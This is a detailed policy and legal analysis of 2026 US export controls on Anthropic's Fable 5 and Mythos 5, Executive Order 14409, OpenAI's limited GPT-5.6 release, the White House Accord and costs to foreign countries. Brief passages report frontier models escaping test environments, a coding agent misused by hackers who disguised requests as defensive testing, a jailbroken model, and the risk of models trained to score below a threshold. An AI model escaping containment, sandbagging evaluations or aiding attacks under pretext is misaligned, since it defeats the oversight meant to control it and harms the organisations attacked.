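The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* is broader than the debate suggested. It covers access by any foreign person if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy, although one supporter told the House that it concerned users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would also extend is-informed letters to remote access. If the bill became law, a future Secretary could repeat most of the June order on a much firmer legal basis. However,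 the bill does not amend section 4817, so the emerging-technology power would still cover only exports and transfers.

Senators from both parties had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and is awaiting action there, according to Latham & Watkins.

### The case for the government's authority

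On 15 June, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department adviser, gave the best-known defence of the order's legality. He called the legal framework plausible on its face, but his support depended on what the government was controlling.

Rozenshtein found weights the easiest case, since a file of weights is an item of technology. A control on weights would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees who can open the file but would not affect ordinary users. He warned that it might exclude researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

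His more original argument is that the model's answers may be exports. If Fable 5 explains how to build a cyberattack tool that the regulations control, the explanation may be information necessary to develop that tool. It would then count as technology, and sending it to a user abroad would be an export even though the model did not move. This argument avoids the problem with the advisory opinions because the user does receive the answer.

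Most answers contain nothing of the kind, so this theory justifies a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic could not reliably block the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein recognised this and wrote that the government would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution. The case would then depend on how serious Amazon's finding was, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about most.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick did not use this theory. His letter required a licence for the two models, and did not name a kind of answer or a controlled item that an answer might help build. The essay adds that the answers did not yet exist, and that under a 2016 BIS rule, potential access to technology alone does not count as a release.

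The government could also argue from the statute that Congress wrote that export "includes" the two kinds of transfer, so the term may cover others. Congress also authorised the Commerce Secretary to take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, unless another law prohibits it. But a court would probably hesitate to read such general words as granting power over every foreign user of American online software, especially after BIS disclaimed that power for so long.

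Other powers fit online services better. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) introduced limits, in section 744.6 of the regulations, on what Americans may do for foreign military intelligence, whether or not they export anything. BIS could plausibly use these limits to forbid Anthropic to serve Russian military intelligence from any server. It could not use them to cut off a French hospital, and section 744.6 was not one of the letter's two grounds. Treasury sanctions also cover services, and those on Russia already include some cloud services. But the sanctions rest on a different statute, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds them an even weaker basis for an order against all foreigners.

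### A Canadian employee and a server in Virginia

Suppose a Canadian who works for an American law firm asks Fable 5, running on a server in Virginia, to summarise a contract. The legal analysis depends on where she is when she makes the request.

If she is in the firm's Toronto office, the question is whether an item left the United States. Her request enters the country and a summary of the contract leaves it, but the weights do not move. The summary is neither software nor information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so on BIS's traditional view, nothing has been exported. If she had asked for a working attack program and received one, Rozenshtein's theory would apply, and the model's answer might be an export.

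If the user is in Chicago on a work visa, nothing has left the country, so the government has to argue that there was a deemed export, meaning a release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. She sees neither the model's weights nor the program's source code, so there is no release in the usual sense. If she were a permanent resident, she would not be a foreign person, and the order would not apply to her.

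The government might answer that repeated use gradually reveals the model through distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of practicing. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet section 734.13 (BIS, *Export*) excludes object code from deemed exports. If giving a foreigner the whole program as object code is not a release, then letting her send questions to a model should not be one either.

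This comparison helps the employee in Chicago more than the one in Toronto, because the exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States, and sending object code to Canada is an export. The better answer in the Toronto case is that the user receives no part of the program.

The result changes if the server is in Canada. To run Fable 5 there, someone must first send the weights across the border, which is plainly an export. US law therefore gives the government stronger authority over copies of a model in foreign data centres than over a foreigner's use of a copy in Virginia, so a foreign customer who asks for local hosting may strengthen the government's legal position.

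None of this gives the government authority over American users. Export law did not allow Lutnick to order the complete shutdown he wanted. A provider that verified its customers' citizenship could have complied with the letter while continuing to serve Americans.

### The First Amendment

The Constitution may limit such orders even when Congress has authorised them. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts have applied it to export controls. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to publish encryption programs online, and a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

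Weights are a harder case because nobody reads them to learn what another person thinks. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. Courts have long distrusted licensing of speech when officials can refuse without clear standards or keep applicants waiting indefinitely. The June requirement had no end date, and the House members who wrote to Lutnick had to ask what criteria he would use to grant a licence or restore access.

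A model's answers look more like speech, and Americans have a constitutional right to receive information. But the letter left Americans free to use both models, and foreigners abroad generally cannot invoke the First Amendment. An American company whose foreign staff lost access has a better claim than either group, though it would still need to show that the order restricted speech and not just the use of a tool.

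Congress has also given some protection by statute. The Berman Amendment prevents the president from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials", such as publications and films. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* states that the export regulations lack this limit, but Congress wrote it into the 2018 Act. Section 4813(b) generally withholds authority over anything the limit protects, and section 4817 repeats the limit for emerging technologies. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the Berman Amendment when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. However, the Treasury applies the protection to materials that already exist, whereas Fable 5, unlike TikTok, writes each answer on request.

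Anthropic could also argue that the government was retaliating against it for speaking. Officials may not use a lawful power for that purpose, whether or not a model is itself speech. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on this basis in August. She found that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk to make an example of it for criticising the government. In September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Retaliation would be harder to prove for the June order than in the case before Lin, because officials were responding to a specific report from Amazon and lifted the controls within weeks.

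### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic negotiated, and the known court challenge came from one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada. Legion sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. Legion argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act and that the models and their answers were protected informational materials.

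Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later. Published reports do not mention a ruling, dismissal or settlement in Legion's case, so its formal outcome is unclear.

The withdrawal gave the government a strong argument for dismissal. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and Legion had asked for relief from an order that no longer existed. However, a defendant cannot always end a case by stopping the challenged conduct if it remains free to resume, and Lutnick had reserved the right to revisit his decision. Courts may also hear a dispute that ends too quickly for them to rule on it, but Legion would have to show a reasonable chance of facing the same kind of order again.

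Even if the case survived, Legion could not win simply by showing that Lutnick had misjudged the danger. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows judges to strike down decisions that are arbitrary or poorly reasoned, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from that law. A judge could still consider whether Lutnick had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave him. The exemption also weakens the export control law's statements of policy, under which the government should use export controls only after full consideration of their economic effects and should limit unilateral controls on items that are widely available abroad. Anthropic's finding that a Chinese model could reproduce the work in Amazon's report is directly relevant to the policy on unilateral controls, but a court might never have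 reason to consider it.

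## How else does the US government influence who gets a model?

The US government has had no export controls on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 since 30 June 2026, but it still influences who can use new American models and when, mostly by making requests of companies. President Trump ordered a voluntary review programme ten days before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, and officials have also asked individual companies for things outside that programme. Companies respond to these requests knowing that the government placed export controls on Anthropic's models.

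### Executive Order 14409

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, so it does not directly bind private companies. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's full text in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a way to identify the models that concern them and a framework for seeing those models early.

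The order calls these models "covered frontier models" and identifies them only by their hacking ability. Agencies must build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models exceed it, after consulting other officials. A model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would apparently not qualify. Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot work out which models the order covers, and a developer may have to ask whether its model is covered.

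Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who then get the model early.

An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days for the government's review, according to IAPP. In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though some summaries describe them as a period before public release. The public gets the model after the partners do, and the order does not limit how long the partners' exclusive access can last.

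The order treats early access as a way to protect American systems. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It does not specify whether a foreign company or an allied government can be a trusted partner.

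Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, interprets this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models before sale as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The centre adds that the same section creates a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

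Section 3(c) gives companies limited protection. It restricts only what that section authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore impose export controls on Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue the government for ignoring the disclaimer.

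### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next company to change a release because of the government. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that the government had asked it to start with this limited release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, quotes this statement and a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch.

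The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, so the request came before the procedure was complete. Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, whereas the geopolitical analysis company Stratfor wrote that the government had vetted them. A company has more freedom if it submits names and waits for objections than if it receives a list, but either way the government knows who will get the model and can object.

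OpenAI complied but objected publicly. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said that such a process should not become normal practice in the long run, but that cooperating was the best way to get wider access. Sobhan reported that Altman described the process as not quite what the company considered optimal. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

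The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the first recipients as a small set of American companies. A business in Paris or Seoul therefore could not use the best new model, much as if an export order had blocked it. But the government had issued no public order that the business could challenge. When Legion LegalTech lost Fable 5, it could ask a court to cancel Lutnick's letter. A customer waiting for GPT-5.6 would have had to explain why the government was responsible for a decision that OpenAI had made itself, at an official's request.

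### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. He made the case in the think tank's August article. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) returned to it in October and examined what the public still did not know about the framework.

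Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step does and Congress never created a licensing authority. In his account, the government sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it first and tells the company when it can release it to everyone. He regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model, and he is certain that OpenAI took note of them before agreeing to limit GPT-5.6.

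Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. In a post on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation called the executive order an involuntary approval system in practice and said that events had confirmed the prediction. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* wrote of a "shadow AI policy" in which the White House opposes regulation but shapes the industry by intervening in individual cases.

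The evidence that a company needs approval to release a model comes mainly from Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In the first case the government had a specific report of a weakness, and in the second OpenAI agreed to a request. Neither OpenAI in its statement nor Altman in his post said what would have happened if the company had refused. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a president holding this power without published rules or a check by Congress and the courts.

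The arrangement is also less orderly than the term "licensing system" suggests. A company that holds a licence can normally rely on it, and one that is refused can ask for reasons and often appeal. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave the government a preview of Fable 5 before release and worked with it to reduce the risks. Anthropic still received the export order three days after the launch. Providers therefore face some of the burdens of licensing without the security of a licence.

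### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Several senators had also written to request information, but in early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to provide any.

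Conner's October article lists three open questions: which models the framework covers, who can read the document, and whether the framework prevents providers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last matters most to other countries. Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable 5's safeguards, which gave Britain some knowledge of the model's dangers before launch. If the framework forbids this, allied governments would have less time to prepare their banks and hospitals for a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software.

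The executive order requires confidentiality and nondisclosure protections when a developer gives the US government access to a model, but does not say whether the developer may show the model to anyone else during the same period. On one reading, a foreign testing institute would be one of the "other trusted partners", so it would get access after the US government and would need US agreement to be chosen. On another, the order leaves providers free to share with whomever they like. The framework may resolve this, but providers that have signed confidentiality terms may be unable to tell their foreign customers how.

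The administration's main reply to its critics is that the programme is voluntary. When Trump signed the order, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security", in remarks that IAPP quotes from The New York Times. That fairly describes the order's text, but she said it before the export controls and the GPT-5.6 request, which are the basis of the criticism.

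There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking test secret, because publishing it could help developers train models to score below the threshold and reveal which attacks the government fears most. The case seems weaker for the rules on sharing with allies or choosing partners. Conner points out that an administration could give one political party's organisation early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. He does not allege that either has happened, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting such favouritism while the rules are secret.

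### The White House Accord

The administration's next agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was public. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX.

The signing followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had got out of test environments. The companies promised four layers of control over frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

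1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

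The Accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five that the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitment to hold the meeting is weaker than the others, because the White House's wording, given in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is that each company will "aim to" do so. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

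Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. It says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The Accord does not determine who may use a model, so it affects access less directly than the June framework. It could still matter if auditors find serious problems, because officials who learned of a failed audit would have a documented reason to ask a company to delay a release. In June, officials had acted on a report from a competitor's researchers. Foreign governments did not sign the Accord, and its published terms do not entitle them to the auditors' findings.

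### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government can also use its position as a customer to pressure a provider. Its dispute with Anthropic over military use began months before Fable 5. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and rejected restrictions from a supplier. When the two sides could not agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

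The designation effectively bars federal agencies and government contractors from doing business with Anthropic, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that has supported Anthropic in court. EFF estimated that the sanctions would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars if a judge had not temporarily blocked them. The loss extends beyond the government's own purchases because a contractor may have to stop using Claude to keep its federal work.

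Competitors could see the consequences for Anthropic. Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own agreement to provide AI on classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. The government also proposed contract terms that HSF Kramer describes as giving it free rein over any AI tool it buys. Under such terms, providers seeking federal business would have to give up the kind of restriction Anthropic had sought.

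Anthropic has had mixed results in court. In August, Judge Lin in California found unconstitutional retaliation, but that ruling did not remove the parallel designation, which a federal appeals court in Washington upheld 2-1 on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority in Washington accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to HSF Kramer's November analysis of the decision. A military that depends on a closed model has reason to worry that the supplier might change it or refuse a task. A foreign government that uses Claude has the same worry, and also faces the risk that the US government might order the change. The Pentagon can blacklist one supplier and buy from another American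 company on its own terms. A foreign government can also change suppliers, but if its best alternatives are American, they are subject to US authority too.

The designation does not stop Anthropic from serving foreign customers or private customers without federal contracts. It affects them indirectly, through what Anthropic and its competitors may agree to in order to avoid similar treatment. It also did not end all government use of Anthropic's models, since the June list of organisations cleared for Mythos 5 included government agencies.

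### Export controls as a threat

In an October interview, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, vowed to use export controls, among other executive tools, against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, where he handles the government's relationship with AI developers.

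Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael compared export controls with earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of certain technology, and also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department. To show that the government would act, Michael said Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. He added that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

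The two-hour figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which more than four hours passed between the officials' call and Lutnick's letter. Both accounts could be right if the final refusal came later in the afternoon. In both, the government moved from a request to a legal prohibition within a day, which is what matters to other providers.

Michael's comparison with encryption also has a weakness, because EFF challenged the government's encryption controls in the 1990s and the government lost important First Amendment cases over them.

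Michael's remarks could cause the government further legal trouble. Lutnick's letter relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models. If the Commerce Department issued another letter after a company declined a request, the company could cite Michael to argue that the real purpose was to make it cooperate. That would not be enough to win, because the government can want cooperation and also be responding to a real security danger, and Michael does not run the department. But his remarks would give a judge some evidence of motive, which is usually hard to obtain.

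Much of the harm from using export controls in this way falls on people who are not part of the dispute. The government pressures the provider by threatening to cut off its foreign customers. In June Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can reliably identify foreign users, a future order could leave American customers online, and the administration would face fewer complaints at home.

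### Which obligations are binding?

The measures below fall into three groups: legal duties, promises that officials have linked to a penalty, and promises that a company can safely break.

| Measure | Legal status | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence requirement | Binding on the provider while in force | Fines, and prison for wilful violations |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Binding on agencies and contractors | They must stop buying from the provider |
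| Early access under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for providers, under threat | None in the order, but officials could turn to export controls |
| Request to limit a release, as with GPT-5.6 | Voluntary, under threat | Unknown, since OpenAI agreed |
| Anthropic's commitments of 30 June | Voluntary in form, under explicit threat | Commerce may reimpose export controls |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No stated penalty |

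The threat is clearest for Anthropic, because Lutnick put it in writing when he lifted the controls. For other providers, it is an inference from Anthropic's treatment and Michael's remarks. His warning was broad enough to cover a company that abandoned the Accord, though the Accord contains no such sanction.

The strength of the threat depends on whether answering a foreigner's prompt legally counts as an export. If a court ruled that it does not, the Commerce Department could still control the transfer of weights, but it would lose its quickest way to close a model to users abroad. Providers would then be freer to refuse the government's requests. Until a provider brings such a case, officials can keep using a power whose limits no court has tested.

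## What do countries without a frontier developer stand to lose?

The June order cut foreign users off for only 18 days, so it probably did little direct harm to other countries. A longer or wider cut-off would do more, because they increasingly use frontier models to protect their computer networks and do ordinary work. Their dependence also gives the home state an advantage in negotiations, and the home state may learn before they do about dangers that new models reveal.

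### Reactions abroad

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against overreliance on particular models. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, Woodward and Rogoyski report. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been trying out the model and had now lost it, IAPP reported. However, Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so a hospital is unlikely to have come to depend on it.

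The European Commission was more guarded. Its spokesperson for technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He added that the episode further showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The Commission had launched a programme to reduce dependence on foreign technology earlier that month, so the order strengthened the case for a policy it already had.

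*Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, gave a graver assessment. The council wrote that the "kill switch", the remote disabling of a service, had gone from a threat to a reality. It recalled that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. Those measures targeted a hostile government and one individual, whereas the June order reached the public of every allied country. The council feared that AI would change from a commodity, which becomes cheaper and more widely available, into a scarce resource controlled by a few actors.

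The White House replied that it was balancing innovation with security concerns that affected America's allies as well.

AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), published on 19 June while both models were still offline, made the main case that Europe was not yet much worse off, except in some cyber defence work. It predicted that access would return, because the order also locked out foreign employees whom Anthropic needed to develop its next models. Until then, it argued, Europeans could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considered comparable to Fable 5, or open models that were only months behind. The prediction proved right when Lutnick lifted the controls 11 days later.

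### Cyber defence

Foreign organisations got the Mythos models later than American ones, both when Anthropic first shared them and when they came back after the order.

| 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model |
|---|---|
| April | 12 American technology and financial firms get Mythos Preview |
| Around early June | About 200 firms have access, and the EU gains it about two months after the first Americans |
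| 12 June | Anthropic switches off Mythos 5 for every customer |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department clears more than 100 American institutions for Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic has restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations, while foreign ones wait |

The figure of about two months for the EU's delay comes from AI Frontiers. The EU probably received Mythos Preview, since Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 until 9 June. Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so the EU may have kept access to Mythos Preview when those two models went offline. In July, SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* described Mythos 5 as still available only to approved organisations.

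Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Europe could get much of that benefit without having the model. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a ministry in Lisbon receives the same repair as a bank in Ohio. The delay in getting the model mattered more for software that only Europeans use, such as a national tax system or a bank's own payment program, because American firms had little reason to examine it.

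Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a cut-off can weaken defenders while leaving attackers with tools that are nearly as good. Attackers can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards. They can also misuse closed models through ordinary accounts, as a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state did in 2025. The hackers disguised their requests to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive testing, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. The hackers got into a few of them.

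The point about ordinary accounts does not fit the June order well, because Anthropic switched off both models for hackers too. But if an order exempted Americans, a spy with a false American identity might keep using a model that a Norwegian power company had lost. Attackers can still use open-weight models in either case, though the July tests of Kimi K3 showed that these are weaker at breaking into networks.

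What defenders lose also depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that defenders do not need a frontier model for much of their work, such as sorting through security logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs to make first. A stronger model probably helps more with finding unknown flaws. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent for finding software flaws, discovered a critical weakness in the database engine SQLite. Only attackers had known about it, and Big Sleep found it in time for developers to fix it before anyone exploited it.

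The security experts who asked the administration to lift the order wrote that it had taken "the best models away from defenders", but also that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. The second claim weakens the first, because if other models were nearly as good, defenders who could switch lost little.

Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without the models because their safeguards were inadequate. AI Frontiers replied that defenders need such models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Hackers in any country where a model is still available can also use it to attack European systems, which weakens Salla's argument.

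Attacks are also becoming cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) showing that, within 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated corporate attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. On 22 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier AI was about to make hackers far more capable and called for urgent action, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026). Four days later, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for institutions in only one of the five countries.

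The threat has since reached several governments. On 30 November Canada disclosed that attackers "using AI-enabled tools" had targeted its networks (Wright, *Governments of Canada and the U.K Become the Latest Targets*, 2026). The foreign minister said the breach affected about 125,000 documents (Associated Press, *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack*, 2026). Britain and the European Commission had already made similar disclosures (Slashdot, *Canada Joins UK, European Commission In Reporting AI-Assisted Cyberattack*, 2026).

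Better access to American models would not necessarily have prevented these attacks, which became public months after the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had ended. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can uncover. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise find that AI-run campaigns have so far relied on familiar failings, such as missing updates and default passwords. An organisation that has not installed last year's updates has more urgent work than looking for new flaws. Losing a frontier model would hurt well-run organisations most, since they have already fixed the obvious problems.

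### Productivity

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that when a country loses access to frontier models, its firms become less secure and fall behind competitors that still have the models. They think the loss of competitiveness may matter as much as the loss of security for small, open economies that sell digital services.

In June the second cost was probably low. AI Frontiers points out that most tasks in the European economy did not need Anthropic's best models, and that many businesses already chose cheaper Chinese ones. European governments had also built American models less deeply into their administration and infrastructure than they had American cloud services. The French AI and Digital Council, though alarmed, conceded in a footnote that the most advanced models did not yet necessarily bring significant productivity gains.

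A formula can show what makes a cut-off expensive:

**L = p × [(D/365) × V × (1 − f) + S]**

- L is the expected loss per year.
- p is the yearly chance of a cut-off.
- D is its length in days.
- V is the yearly value of the model to its users.
- f is the share of that value that they keep by using a fallback, meaning another model or system.
- S is the cost of switching to the fallback.

The figures in the table are illustrative and do not estimate any country's actual losses. They are calculated for a model worth €100 million a year to a group of firms (V = €100 million) and a cut-off that is certain to happen (p = 1).

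| Length of cut-off (D) | Share of value kept (f) | Switching cost (S) | Loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 0.8 | 0 | about €1 million |
| 18 days | 0.8 | €2 million | about €3 million |
| 365 days | 0.8 | 0 | €20 million |
| 365 days | 0.5 | 0 | €50 million |

In the first row, the firms lose a fifth of the model's value for 18 days, which is about €1 million (18/365 × €100 million × 0.2). The loss in the last row is about 50 times as large because the cut-off lasts 20 times as long and the firms lose two and a half times as much of the model's value with the poorer fallback.

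Switching costs matter most in a short cut-off. With a fallback that keeps 80 per cent of the value, switching for 18 days preserves about €3.9 million, so it is worth the €2 million it costs. If the cut-off lasted only a week, switching would preserve about €1.5 million, and the firms would do better to wait. On 12 June Anthropic's customers had to decide whether to switch without knowing how long the order would last.

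A long cut-off can account for most of the expected loss even if it is unlikely. If the case in the last row has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is €2.5 million a year, more than if the case in the first row were certain to happen every June. The small cost of the actual order is therefore poor evidence that the risk is small.

AI Frontiers said the economic harm would grow if the restrictions continued (raising D in the formula) and the gap between American models and the alternatives became much wider (lowering f). It considered neither likely in the near term.

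The fallback could also get worse without any change in the technology, if the government restricted several American providers at once. The AI Frontiers commentary relied on OpenAI as the fallback, but a week after it appeared, OpenAI withheld GPT-5.6 from the general public. Foreign firms could still use GPT-5.5.

Even a provider free to accept new customers may lack the computing power to serve them. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened limits on paying users at peak hours because it was short of capacity. A value of f that is realistic for one firm may be too high for a whole continent switching providers on the same day.

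Businesses will also find it harder to switch away from these models as they build more of their work around them. Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, told the Science Media Center that a restriction during a diplomatic conflict could seriously damage the European economy if its processes could not function without strong AI, according to The Decoder. In that case, f would be low and S would be high.

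The formula uses an average yearly value, so it suits steady work such as programming or translation better than it suits security, where the loss can come all at once. A bank might go without the best model for eleven months and lose nothing, then suffer an attack that the model would have helped it prevent.

### Bargaining power

A home state can benefit from its power to cut off a model without exercising that power. Woodward and Rogoyski call this "alignment diplomacy". Because the home government can restore access for some countries and not others, it can ask for something in return, such as limits on technological cooperation with China, security commitments or purchases from the home state's companies.

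Their example is the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in a partnership that includes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus. That agreement mainly concerned chips and data centres, which the Emirates could not get elsewhere in the same quality and quantity. In June 2026 Washington demanded changes from Anthropic, but there is no public sign that it demanded anything from foreign governments. The argument that countries without a frontier developer lose bargaining power over models therefore rests on what the home state could do.

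Other countries have little they can threaten the United States with in return. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in building data centres or producing chips to make the administration reconsider. But he thought Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses.

AI Frontiers is more hopeful, because American developers also depend on other countries. Their chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and some of their revenue comes from foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that growing foreign revenue makes a cut-off commercially unattractive, but note that the government overrode Anthropic's commercial interests in June. Commercial interests also protect some countries better than others. Losing the European market would hurt an American provider,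 but losing a small country with few paying users and no part in making chips would have little effect.

The threat can be expensive even if nobody carries it out. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with GPS. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. These systems brought benefits of their own, but countries spent part of the money because they could not be sure the United States would keep its promise. The formula above does not include this kind of spending.

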